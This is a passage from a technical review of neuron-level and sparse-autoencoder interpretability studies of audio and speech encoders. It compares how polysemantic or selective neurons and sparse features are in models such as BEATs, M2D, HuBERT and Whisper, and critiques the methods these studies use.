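Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by the training objectives. A supervised encoder is trained only to predict labels. The classifier reads the output of the last block, so training pushes that block to represent whatever separates a dog from a cat or rain from applause, and it can discard other details without increasing the error. The outputs of early blocks are used in many later computations, so training puts less pressure on those blocks to specialise in any class. This would produce broad neurons at the start and narrower ones towards the end.

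Masked prediction doesn't create the same pressure. BEATs has to predict the codes of hidden patches, each a small piece of the spectrogram. To do this well, the encoder may need to represent how a bark fades or which frequencies continue through a gap. The task doesn't prioritize distinguishing two animals over distinguishing the start of a bark from its end. Deep neurons can therefore remain useful for many kinds of sound.

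If the explanation is right, fine-tuning a self-supervised encoder on labels should make its deeper neurons more focused. Fine-tuned BEATs tests this directly, and it falls between the AST and frozen BEATs, as predicted. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because comparing fine-tuned with frozen BEATs doesn't involve the image weights that complicate the comparison with the AST.

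It is less clear that masked prediction *encourages* polysemantic neurons. The curve would also be flat if neurons were mixed from the start and masked prediction did nothing to separate them. An untrained copy of BEATs would help distinguish these possibilities, but all three encoders in the comparison had already been trained extensively. If the untrained copy's neurons were as mixed as those of frozen BEATs, pre-training would have preserved the mixing. If they were less mixed, pre-training would have caused some of it. On the project's website, Wu and colleagues write more cautiously that the flat result "may be attributed to" self-supervised pre-training.

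The counts are compatible with the stronger claim that neurons are polysemantic "for exploring high-level features", but they don't provide evidence for it. Neither count separates high-level features, such as the source of a sound, from low-level ones, such as pitch, because a caption can mention both and K-means groups the sentences only by similarity.

Training on labels doesn't necessarily give each class its own neurons, either. When Wu and colleagues switched off the neurons in fine-tuned BEATs whose descriptions related to "water drops", the network became much less confident about other water sounds, including "toilet flush" and "pouring water", while its confidence about most unrelated classes changed less. These neurons appear to help the network recognize several similar sounds. A deep neuron can thus become narrower through training on labels and still respond to several of the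 classes it was trained to distinguish.

### Later work on self-supervised encoders

No later study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer count on another self-supervised encoder, although polysemantic neurons have become a common starting assumption. *AR&D* (2026), for example, assumes that neurons in large audio-language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, and proposes a way to separate them. But those models combine audio with a language model, so polysemantic neurons in them would not confirm the result for BEATs.

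*Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) starts from the related hypothesis that neurons carrying information about the speaker may also depend on which speech sound is being spoken. It examines wav2vec 2.0 and MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT that takes spectrograms as input. The activation of a neuron that responds to one person's "ee" would reflect both the voice and the vowel, but whether that makes the neuron polysemantic is debatable, since "this person saying this vowel" could also count as one specific concept.

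*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) provides the closest later comparison, between the self-supervised encoder M2D and a supervised network with the same architecture. The supervised network learned AudioSet's labels from random starting weights, which avoids the problem with the AST's image weights and makes the two networks easier to compare than the AST and frozen BEATs.

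Kawamura and colleagues searched the whole network for class-specific neurons, which are active on few of the classes in a dataset, rather than counting concepts at each depth. On average over eight datasets, M2D had 101.7 such neurons per class and the supervised network had 55.2. At first sight, this is evidence against the view that self-supervised training produces mixed neurons.

The neuron counts are also consistent with many neurons responding to several classes. For ESC-50, Kawamura and colleagues considered only the most selective 2% of neurons, at most 737 out of 36,864. M2D had an average of 37.9 class-specific neurons for each of the 50 classes, or 1,895 neuron-class pairings. Since at most 737 neurons account for these pairings, each neuron used must belong to an average of at least about 2.6 classes. The same calculation gives a minimum average of about 1.7 for the supervised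 network.

Many of the M2D neurons that Kawamura and colleagues selected for responding to few classes still respond to more than one. Some of those classes may sound alike, in which case a neuron could be detecting a single acoustic property that they share.

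## The view that many neurons are selective for one property

A neuron that responds to several classes of sound may be detecting one property that those classes share. If many neurons work like this, researchers can learn what an encoder represents, even a self-supervised one, by looking for these neurons one at a time.

Most of the evidence comes from searches for selective neurons. Kawamura and colleagues searched M2D using recordings of environmental sound, speech and music. Two earlier studies searched speech encoders for neurons that track speech sounds, gender, pitch and speakers. None of these studies claims that every neuron is selective, so the number of neurons counted as selective depends heavily on each study's criterion.

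### Scoring neurons by how few classes activate them

Kawamura and colleagues score each neuron with Audio Activation Probability Entropy, or AAPE. They first compute P(c), the share of clips in class c on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They then divide each share by the sum over all classes, so that the results add up to 1, and take the entropy:

P̃(c) = P(c) / Σ P(c′)

AAPE = −Σ P̃(c) log P̃(c)

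Both sums run over all the classes in a dataset. The entropy is low when a few classes account for most of the neuron's activity. A neuron that is active on only one class scores 0, and one that is equally often active on k classes and never on the others scores log k. Some invented neurons show how this works with four classes:

| Neuron | Dog | Cough | Rain | Siren | AAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
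| A | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.39 |
| D | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.39 |

Neuron D has a perfect score although it misses 98% of the dog clips. For this reason, Kawamura and colleagues don't rely on AAPE alone but apply three filters:

1. They remove the 5% of neurons that are least active.
2. They keep the neurons with the lowest AAPE. The cut-off is the lowest 1% for most datasets and the lowest 2% for ESC-50 and GISE-51, which have more diverse classes. For M2D, 1% is about 370 neurons.
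3. They assign a neuron to a class if its activation probability for that class is among the highest 5%.

The remaining neurons are called class-specific. A neuron can pass the last filter for more than one class, in which case it counts towards each.

AAPE adapts a score for text models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used the same entropy to find neurons in large language models that respond to particular languages. They set the last cut-off at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. A neuron in that model therefore counted as French-specific only if it was active on more than half the words and word fragments in French text.

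AAPE ignores how strongly a neuron responds. Suppose neuron E outputs 5 for every dog and 0.1 for everything else. It distinguishes dogs from other sounds, but it has the worst possible AAPE because its output is always above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for text models and compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that the entropy score picked out for English made no measurable difference to the model's English, but those that the new method found did. In audio encoders, a class may likewise have neurons that distinguish it even when AAPE finds none.

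It is also unclear what counts as "active" on a clip, because Kawamura and colleagues don't specify how they pool a neuron's activations.

### Class-specific neurons in eight datasets

Kawamura and colleagues mostly chose datasets in which each clip has a single sound source, so that background sounds would not cause a neuron's response. They ran the same procedure on M2D and on the supervised network trained on AudioSet.

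| Dataset | Sounds and classes | Neurons per class, M2D | Neurons per class, supervised | Classes covered, M2D | Classes covered, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Acted speech, 6 emotions | 172.0 | 98.7 | 100% | 100% |
| ESC-50 | 50 sound events | 37.9 | 24.7 | 98% | 94% |
| GISE-51 | 51 sound events | 42.3 | 23.4 | 100% | 80% |
| GTZAN | Music, 10 genres | 70.2 | 48.1 | 100% | 75% |
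| NSynth | Synthesizer notes, 11 instrument families or 9 octaves | 98.5 | 49.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Surge | Synthesizer notes, 9 octaves | 164.9 | 81.7 | 100% | 100% |
| VoxCeleb1 | Speech, by gender and 35 nationalities | 28.7 | 8.4 | 100% | 49% |
| VoxForge | Speech, 6 languages | 199.2 | 106.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 101.7 | 55.2 | 100% | 87% |

Coverage is the share of classes that have class-specific neurons. M2D covers nearly every class in every dataset, and it has more neurons per class in all eight, from about 1.5 times as many for GTZAN to 3.4 times as many for VoxCeleb1. (The 75% for GTZAN is odd, since seven of ten genres would be 70% and eight would be 80%.)

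Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the supervised network is limited by the classes it learned, while masked prediction produces neurons that also suit new classes. VoxCeleb1 fits this explanation because AudioSet has no labels for nationality. But the supervised network covers all the classes in VoxForge and Surge, even though AudioSet has no labels for spoken languages or octaves either. VoxCeleb1 also has the least data per class, with 1,500 clips in total and about 43 per nationality before any split by gender, so its activation probabilities are the least reliable.

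The number of neurons per class is not very informative by itself. The second filter keeps the same share of neurons however many classes there are, which helps to explain why M2D has 199.2 neurons for each of six languages but only 37.9 for each of 50 sound events. Comparing the two networks on the same dataset avoids this problem, but a higher count can still mean that each neuron counts towards more classes, as the totals for ESC-50 suggest. Coverage is a better measure here because it doesn't increase when a class that already has neurons gets more.

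### Which classes share neurons

Kawamura and colleagues looked for what the class-specific neurons have in common by using intersection over union to compare the sets of neurons assigned to different classes.

The clearest result is for gender. In M2D, the neurons selective for women's voices in VoxCeleb1 overlap mainly with those selective for women's voices in CREMA-D, and the same holds for men. The two datasets have different recordings and speakers, so these neurons appear to respond to something about the voices rather than to a peculiarity of one dataset. The supervised network shows almost no such overlap. AudioSet has separate labels for male and female speech, so a lack of labels doesn't obviously explain the difference, though many of its speech clips carry only the general speech label.

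Pitch gives a similar result in both networks. Although NSynth and Surge contain notes from different kinds of synthesis, neurons selective for an octave in one dataset are often selective for the same octave in the other, especially at the low and high ends of the range.

The neurons for sound events overlap much less between datasets, even when the classes have nearly the same name. "Toilet flush" and "laughter" match relatively well, but the neurons for "cough" overlap more with those for "dog" than with those for coughing in the other dataset, and the neurons for "train" overlap more with those for "wind". Kawamura and colleagues suggest that some coughs sound like barks and that many train recordings contain wind noise. If so, a neuron shared by "cough" and "dog" would be detecting a property of both sounds, while one shared by "train" and "wind" would be detecting wind that the label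 "train" leaves out.

Within datasets, classical music and jazz share more neurons than other pairs of genres, perhaps because neither relies on vocals as much as pop does. Anger and happiness also share many neurons, which may reflect the energy in an excited voice. Disgust, fear, sadness and neutral speech form a second group. Fear doesn't fit this explanation well, because frightened speech is usually excited too.

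The explanation for why some languages share neurons is also incomplete. German and English share neurons, as do Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Kawamura and colleagues point out that German and English weaken unstressed vowels more than the Romance languages do. But Russian, which is grouped with the three Romance languages here, also weakens unstressed vowels strongly.

The overlap is greatest between classes that sound alike, which would be unexpected if neurons combined unrelated concepts at random. Some of what looks like polysemanticity when researchers use class names may therefore be selectivity for an acoustic property. *AND* offers some support for this from a supervised encoder, AST. The word "loud" appeared in the descriptions of about 41% of the AST units examined, and the top clips of these units tended to have a higher amplitude. A unit that responds to loudness would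 look more mixed than it is if it were described by a list of class names.

But Kawamura and colleagues proposed the shared properties after seeing which classes overlapped, and they didn't measure those properties in the clips. One can usually find something that two sounds have in common. A stronger test would choose the property first. For example, researchers could give the encoder synthetic bursts of noise, which are neither coughs nor barks, and vary how suddenly each burst starts. If the neurons shared by "cough" and "dog" detect sudden bursts, their activations should fall as the onset becomes more gradual.

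### Neurons for speech sounds, gender and pitch

Speech is better suited to choosing properties in advance, because phoneticians have already described its sounds in detail. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that track three properties: the broad class of a speech sound, the speaker's gender, and pitch. They worked mainly with MelHuBERT and used recordings in which every frame is labelled with its phone, or individual speech sound.

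Their method doesn't ask whether an activation is above zero. Instead, it compares the neurons in a layer with each other:

1. In each frame, the 1% of neurons with the largest activations, ignoring the sign, count as active. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, that is about 31.
2. For each phone, the method selects the neurons that are active in more than 1% of its frames. This is the rate at which every neuron would be active if all were equally likely to be.
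3. For a group of phones, such as the 15 vowels, it keeps the neurons selected for at least 80% of the phones in the group.
4. It removes every neuron that also passes step 3 for another group.

If N₁, N₂, … are the sets of neurons that pass step 3 for each group, the neurons specific to group i are

G_i = N_i \ (the union of all N_j with j ≠ i)

and the property neurons are the union of all the G_i. For speech sounds, the groups are vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants. For gender, Lin and colleagues repeat the first two steps separately for men and women. For pitch, they use three ranges divided at about 129 and 180 Hz and leave out the unvoiced consonants, which have no pitch.

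This definition of selectivity is fairly weak because it does not require a large difference between groups. A neuron counts as specific to women if, for every phone, it is active in 1.1% of frames from women and 0.9% of frames from men. It also counts if it passes step 2 for all phones spoken by women and for 75% of those spoken by men.

However, the activation patterns contain more structure than the definition requires. Lin and colleagues described each phone by the set of neurons it activates and plotted the phones in two dimensions, with similar sets close together. Nasal consonants such as "m" and "n" formed one group, and diphthongs, the vowels that glide from one sound to another, formed another. Sounds such as "w" and "y", which share features of vowels and consonants, were between the two groups. The method uses phone labels but no information about which phones resemble each other,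 so the similarities must come from the network or the recordings.

Lin and colleagues found groupings by phone class, gender and pitch in HuBERT and WavLM as well, but the gender and pitch groupings were weak in wav2vec 2.0. Findings from one self-supervised encoder therefore may not hold for all of them.

Some neurons are selective for more than one property. In MelHuBERT's first layer, the overlap between gender neurons and pitch neurons is especially large, as expected, because women's voices are higher on average. A neuron labeled "female" may therefore detect high pitch rather than gender. The same could be true of the gender neurons in M2D, because the comparison between VoxCeleb1 and CREMA-D did not match men and women for pitch.

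### From gender to individual speakers

If neurons can track gender, some might also track individual voices. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* adapts the property-neuron method to look for information about the speaker, but it does not treat each speaker as a group, because the method would find very few neurons with so many groups.

The study instead sorts the recordings into two clusters by i-vector, a compact numerical summary of a voice that requires no speaker labels. One cluster was 97% male and the other 90% female, so the "speaker" neurons identified this way are largely gender neurons. A neuron qualifies if it responds to one of the two voice clusters across several clusters of speech sounds. Many neurons qualified when the study used three sound clusters, which roughly separate vowels from consonants. The neurons for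 voices and speech sounds together made up an average of 28% of each layer in MelHuBERT and 25% in wav2vec 2.0, and pruning all the others preserved most of the models' ability to identify speakers.

With 39 or 100 sound clusters, few voice neurons remained outside the first and last layers. Part of this drop follows from the definition, because a voice neuron must pass the test in every cluster, so more clusters mean more chances to fail. But Lin and colleagues also used 39 phones, and a neuron that tracked gender regardless of what a person said should pass for most of them. The drop suggests that many voice neurons in the middle layers also depend on the speech sound.

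Selective neurons are therefore easiest to find for broad properties with two or three groups. There is much less evidence for neurons dedicated to a single phone or person. It is unclear whether such neurons are rare or whether the method finds few because it discards any neuron that two groups share. Sharing becomes more likely as the number of groups grows.

### Where selective neurons lie

The location of selective neurons depends on the property. In MelHuBERT, activation patterns separate the classes of speech sounds at every layer, most clearly at the eighth. They separate gender and pitch best in the first two layers and the last one, and the middle layers have far fewer neurons for these two properties. Early layers also have many more property neurons than the last layer. Lin and colleagues suggest that information is harder to access in early layers, so the network needs more neurons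 to represent it.

Researchers have found partly similar results with probing, which means training a small classifier on a layer's output to see what information it contains. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 speech models and found basic acoustic properties in the initial layers and more abstract traits in the middle ones. In larger models, information that distinguishes speakers became available again in the deep layers. This fits the return of gender neurons in MelHuBERT's last layer. However, a probe can detect information that is spread over many neurons, so this result does not show that single neurons carry the speaker information.

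According to *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026), the neurons most selective for language in the speech encoder of SeamlessM4T, a translation system, lie mainly in layers 4 to 10.

A broader search points to the end of the encoder. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond more to real speech than to random noise in the encoders of three systems that answer questions about audio. In two of the systems, most of these neurons were in the last encoder layer. In the third they were more spread out, though the last layer still had the largest share. (Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept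 Neurons*, examined neurons shared by audio and text, but only in the language model that receives the encoder's output.)

Kawamura and colleagues don't break down their counts by layer, so their results don't show whether M2D's class-specific neurons are concentrated at a particular depth.

### Filters that always return neurons

The main objection to the M2D results is that the second filter keeps a fixed percentage of neurons. Every network has a lowest 1% of AAPE scores, even if its weights are random or the class labels are shuffled. These neurons are more selective than the other 99%, but they may not be very selective. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) similarly notes that, in the text method, a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its score is low enough.

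Chance also makes some neurons look selective. On ESC-50, the highest possible score is 3.91. A neuron active on a random 5% of the clips would score about 3.6, because some classes would happen to contain more of those clips than others. A neuron active on a random half would score about 3.9. Rarely active neurons therefore tend to rank as more selective, although the third filter should remove many of them.

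Some selectivity exists even without training. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) examined simulated networks of brain cells rather than audio encoders. About 36% of the excitatory cells in an average network responded differently to two categories of stimulus, although most did so only weakly. An untrained copy of M2D might also contain neurons that pass the filters, but Kawamura and colleagues did not test one.

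The filters fix how many neurons are kept but not what those neurons respond to. They don't force the neurons selected for women's voices in one dataset to match those selected in another, and the same filters found almost no match in the supervised network. Switching off shared neurons in M2D also affected classification more than switching off random ones, so the selection is unlikely to be only noise. An untrained network would still be a valuable control, because men's and women's voices produce different spectrograms, and even neurons with random weights could respond to that difference.

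The distribution of scores could also help to answer the objection, because the choice of cut-off matters less if a group of neurons stands clearly apart from the rest. Huang and colleagues found such a group when they compared speech with noise. In one encoder with 163,840 neurons, most scores were close to zero, but the 50 highest were at least 13 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, the top 50 would start at only about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their score is not adjusted for each neuron's usual range, so some of these neurons may stand out because all their activations are large. Kawamura and colleagues do not report the distribution of AAPE scores, which would show whether M2D has a distinct group of selective neurons or whether the scores decline gradually, with a cut-off at 1%.

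The property-neuron method does not use a fixed percentage in its final selection, so it can return many neurons in one layer and almost none in another, as it does for gender and pitch. But it has not been tested on an untrained network either, and its low threshold for activity makes such a test important.

Even if the chosen neurons are selective, they may not matter much to the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews mixed evidence. In some experiments, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing others, but in a study of linguistic features it did more damage. Networks can also perform well without learning class-selective neurons, and the paper warns that class selectivity "may be a red herring".

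A neuron can be selective within every dataset and still be polysemantic overall. Kawamura and colleagues score neurons on one dataset at a time, so the same neuron could be specific to women's voices in CREMA-D and to sirens in ESC-50. Their comparisons between datasets would not reveal such a neuron, because they pair speech with speech, notes with notes and sound events with sound events. The study's data already allow a wider comparison, since each neuron has the same identifier in every dataset. The second filter keeps about 370 neurons for CREMA-D and 740 for ESC-50, and random selections of those sizes would share about seven neurons. A much larger overlap would mean that many neurons are selective in both speech and environmental sound, and researchers could then check whether each one detects the same property in both.

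## The view that concepts lie in directions, not in neurons

A neuron that is selective for women's voices among speech recordings and for sirens among other sounds may be part of two unrelated features. On the third view, this is normal, because the network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and most directions have a component along many neurons' axes. A researcher who examines neurons one at a time will therefore mostly find mixtures, plus a few neurons whose axes happen to lie close to a single feature's direction. It would be better to look for the directions themselves, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called sparse features.

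### Why directions might be a better unit

In the pentagon of five sounds, the siren and the door slam have the same first coordinate, 0.31, so no threshold on that coordinate can separate them, however carefully a researcher chooses the clips and labels. Their second coordinates differ, at 0.95 for one and −0.95 for the other. A direction can combine both coordinates, so it can separate sounds that activate one neuron equally.

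The number of neurons is also a limit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that giving every concept its own unit requires at least as many units as concepts. An encoder's design fixes its number of neurons, but researchers can give an SAE as many directions as they like.

Directions can also describe concepts in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Other systems use its vectors, so researchers need a way to describe what those vectors contain.

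Voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, is a simple example of a property that could be a direction. It is the main difference between "d" and "t", and between "b" and "p". If voicing has its own direction, adding it to the vector for "p" should give roughly the vector for "b". *[b] = [d]* (2026) claims that self-supervised speech models have learned this kind of arithmetic. The arithmetic would also work if a single neuron tracked voicing, so it would not rule out neurons as units.

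The view has also succeeded with text. According to Barez and colleagues, many sparse features are substantially more monosemantic than individual neurons, and researchers have shown that some influence what a model does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector at a time and tries to reproduce it. For a vector x, a common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

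x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose that x has 768 numbers and the SAE has 6,144 sparse features, an eightfold expansion.

1. The encoder computes one number per feature from 768 weights and a bias, just as a neuron does.
2. The TopK rule keeps the k largest of the 6,144 results and sets the others to zero. The numbers that remain are the activations of the sparse features.
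3. The decoder has another 768 weights for each feature. It multiplies these weights by the feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to bring the sum closer to the original vector.

A feature's direction is the vector of its 768 decoder weights. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the result as an approximate decomposition of the activations into "feature directions", with the feature activations as coefficients.

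Without the limit on active features in step 2, the SAE could copy its input perfectly and learn nothing, for example by using the 768 original axes as its directions. The limit favours directions that recur in the data. Suppose an SAE has to reproduce the five sounds of the pentagon, one at a time, with a single active feature. If its directions are the two original axes, its closest reproduction of the siren, (0.31, 0.95), is (0, 0.95), which leaves a squared error of about 0.1. If it has one direction per sound, the error is zero. Training therefore favours the five directions, even though the number of sounds is not specified.

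The same SAE would fail if a bark and a siren sounded together, because it could use only one direction. Researchers therefore have to choose a k large enough for the features usually present at once, but small enough to keep the SAE from describing one feature with several directions.

Some SAEs instead limit activity by adding a penalty to the loss, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), so every active feature raises the loss. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Batch-Top-k limits the total number of active features across a batch of frames. With k at 50 and a batch of 1,000 frames, it keeps the 50,000 largest activations, so a frame of busy street noise can use more than 50 features and a frame of silence fewer.

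### AudioSAE

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) describe the largest application of SAEs to general audio and speech encoders in *AudioSAE*. They trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT-base, which is self-supervised, and Whisper-small, which learned from transcripts. They also trained SAEs on a larger version of each model but analysed only the smaller versions in detail.

Each SAE learned from 200,000 batches of 2,500 activation vectors. The encoders produce 50 vectors per second, so this is just under 2,800 hours of sound. About 40% of the vectors came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from environmental and other non-speech sounds. Aparin and colleagues also mixed noise or music into a small share of the clips.

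They compared three rules for limiting activity, dictionary expansion factors of 8 and 32, and values of k from 25 to 200. Batch-Top-k did slightly better than the other two rules, and the larger dictionary reproduced the activations no better than the smaller one. They chose 6,144 sparse features, with an average of 50 (0.8%) active per frame.

These SAEs decompose each layer's 768-dimensional output, not the activations of the neurons inside the layer. If the feed-forward blocks have the usual fourfold expansion, each contains 3,072 neurons, so the dictionary is eight times as large as the layer's output but only twice as large as the set of neurons. AudioSAE is good evidence about what researchers can find in a layer's output, but it doesn't show what happens when sparse features replace neurons.

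### How the sparse features got their names

Aparin and colleagues listened to the clips that activated each feature most strongly, and they used four more systematic methods to name features.

- **Label search.** They took a label such as "laughter" and tested how well each feature separated the labelled samples from all others, trying a series of thresholds. A feature matched the label if its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.5.
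- **Averaged spectrograms.** They cut out one second of spectrogram around each moment when a feature was active and averaged the cuts. A pattern common to the activations stands out in the average, while everything else blurs.
- **Merged captions.** They joined the frames in which a feature was active into two-second pieces, had a captioning model describe each piece, and used GPT-4o mini to merge the captions into one description.
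- **Phoneme alignment.** They used software that marks when each phoneme (a basic speech sound) occurs in a recording. A feature received a phoneme's label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames in which the feature was active.

The label search found features for whispering, laughter, sighs and sneezes. The best HuBERT feature for whispering, number 6106 in layer 4, had an F1-score of 0.6. A detector would get this score if it caught 60% of the whispering and 60% of its detections were correct, so the feature does match whispering, but only roughly. The search found no reliable feature for animal sounds or breathing, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that the encoders spread these concepts over many features.

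Averaged spectrograms revealed two HuBERT features that no list of sound classes would have suggested, one marking where speech begins and the other where it ends. In the average for the first, the energy lies to the right of the centre because sound follows the activation, while in the average for the second it lies to the left.

The merged captions included "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", none of which were labels in the data. The captions worked badly for speech. A feature that responds to the syllable "ba" was captioned "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mainly from music and sound effects. Joining the frames can also create misleading clips. If a feature responds to one vowel, the joined clip contains that vowel from many people, and the model may describe it as a conversation. Caption-based labels are therefore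 no more reliable for sparse features than for neurons.

### What the probes found

For phonemes, Aparin and colleagues tested the labels on 1,000 new recordings, using the last layer of each encoder. The features identified the right phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. HuBERT came close even though it is self-supervised and Whisper was trained on transcripts. But the scoring was generous, because a frame counted as correct if at least one active feature had the right phoneme label, even if others had wrong ones. With dozens of features active at once, this is much easier than choosing one phoneme per frame. The result shows that features for the right phonemes are usually active, but not how often features for wrong phonemes are active too.

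A second set of probes tested for properties of whole recordings: the speaker's gender, whether speech was clean or noisy, five English accents and five emotions. Aparin and colleagues ranked the features by how well they separated the classes, rebuilt the activation vectors from only the highest-ranked features, and trained a classifier on the rebuilt vectors. With all the features included, the classifier was at least as accurate as with the original vectors, and sometimes slightly more accurate for emotions. The SAE therefore hadn't discarded the information these tasks need.

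For the two-way tasks, about 10 to 150 features were enough for nearly full accuracy. Classifying accents and emotions took 500 to 3,000. 3,000 features is almost half the dictionary and about four times the number of coordinates in the original vector. An accent involves vowels, rhythm and intonation, so it isn't surprising that no single feature represents it.

*Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) found a similar pattern in music. It trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 512-dimensional music embeddings and compared the features with about 300 tags, such as genres, moods and instruments. Several features often contributed to the same tag, even when the SAE was very sparse. In these cases researchers have to interpret a group of sparse features, just as they might otherwise have to interpret a group of neurons. This is compatible with the view that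 concepts lie in directions, which doesn't require each human concept to have its own direction.

Whisper sometimes treats noise as speech. Aparin and colleagues trained a probing classifier to predict these errors from the sparse features of non-speech clips. The table gives the classifier's F1-scores on three collections of noise and other sounds, which show how quickly information accumulates.

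| Sparse features used | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The best 100 features do almost as well as all 6,144. The single best feature predicts little, even on WHAM. Whisper made the error on about half of the WHAM clips, so a classifier that always predicted an error would score about 0.68 there.

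Aparin and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on labels by comparing sparse features with brain activity recorded at one electrode while 19 people listened to audiobooks. Of 1,000 frequently active features from each encoder, about 1.5% for HuBERT and 1% for Whisper correlated significantly with brain activity after correction for multiple tests, and many of these responded to particular vowels. This is weak support for sparse features as a unit. The brain responds to the rise and fall of speech, so any signal that follows vowels, including a neuron's activation, could correlate with brain activity.

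### Phonetic features in HuBERT

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE closer to the neurons, on the last feed-forward block of HuBERT-large. The data came from about 762,000 frames of speech in TIMIT, a collection with detailed phonetic labels. For each frame, the SAE encoded the block's 1,024 output values as 4,096 sparse features, with a penalty meant to keep about 3% of them active. Because its input was the block's output, even this SAE didn't receive the activations of the inner neurons.

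Parra examined the features whose activations varied most. They were active in short bursts, and some were more active for particular phonetic classes. Four responded most to affricates, such as the "ch" in "church". Others were more active for stops, such as "t" and "k", than for vowels. But at least three responded to every class of speech sound, and Parra concluded that the features were only partly monosemantic.

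A feature that responds to every class could be tracking loudness or the speaker's voice, but Parra did not test for this. The study also provides less evidence about self-supervised learning than its title suggests, because it used a version of HuBERT fine-tuned on transcribed speech.

### From neurons to sparse features in Whisper

Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, examined neurons before training any SAEs. The neurons came from a feed-forward block about halfway through the four-layer encoder of Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. Many were easy to interpret. Neuron 0, for example, responded most strongly to "m". Neuron 1 responded most strongly to "j" and more weakly to "sh", "ch", "tr", "dr" and "s". Earlier work had treated this as polysemanticity, but Sadov thought the neuron was a "j" detector that responded more weakly to similar sounds.

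The negative activations seemed harder to explain. Neuron 0's most negative values also fell on "m", even though a negative value should mean that "m" is absent if a positive value means that it is present. Neuron 1 showed a similar pattern, with values between −0.17 and −0.15 just before and after its positive peaks. Sadov concluded that the neurons were both interpretable and polysemantic, and took these patterns as evidence that they don't represent sounds in a simple linear way.

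GELU may provide a simpler explanation. Its output is lowest, at about −0.17, when its input is around −0.75, and returns to almost zero when the input is far below that. If a neuron's input is strongly negative before an "m", rises when the "m" begins and falls again when it ends, the output will dip to about −0.17 on the way up and again on the way down. The most negative values would then occur at the edges of the same "m" that produces the peak, so neuron 0 could still detect only one sound.

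Sadov then trained SAEs on the residual stream. One for Whisper tiny had only 200 features, fewer than the residual stream's 384 dimensions, and its features tended to respond to groups of similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". But when Sadov turned down a feature for "th", the sound disappeared from several places in the transcript. In Whisper large-v3, one feature was active at pauses where a writer would put a comma, and multiplying it by 100 filled the transcript with commas. Each demonstration used a single recording, but both tested whether the model uses the feature, which labels alone can't show.

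Another SAE, trained on AudioSet clips, produced features for laughter and keyboard clacking. It also produced a single feature for sirens, animal cries and crying babies, and another for bells, buzzing and honking. These two features look as mixed as many neurons, though the first may detect wailing. Analyzing directions instead of neurons therefore doesn't settle which set of concepts to use.

### EnCodec and the need for sparsity

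Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of EnCodec, a codec that compresses and reconstructs audio, but left EnCodec out of the analysis because its latent space was not sparse enough. The number of features that ever became active was about the same as the number of dimensions, while for HuBERT and Whisper it was at least twice the number of dimensions. An SAE that uses only as many directions as there are dimensions may have found little more than another coordinate system.

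Later attempts with EnCodec had mixed results. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Paek, Zang and colleagues trained SAEs on EnCodec and two other audio autoencoders. Simple classifiers could use the features to pick the right pitch out of 66 with 75% to 87% accuracy across the three systems, so the features contain useful information. But for EnCodec, between 5% and 45% of the features were active at a time, and the smallest dictionary had 2,048 features. Even at 5%, about 102 features would be active to describe a vector that has only 128 numbers in the standard version of EnCodec. By comparison, AudioSAE used about 50 features to describe 768 numbers.

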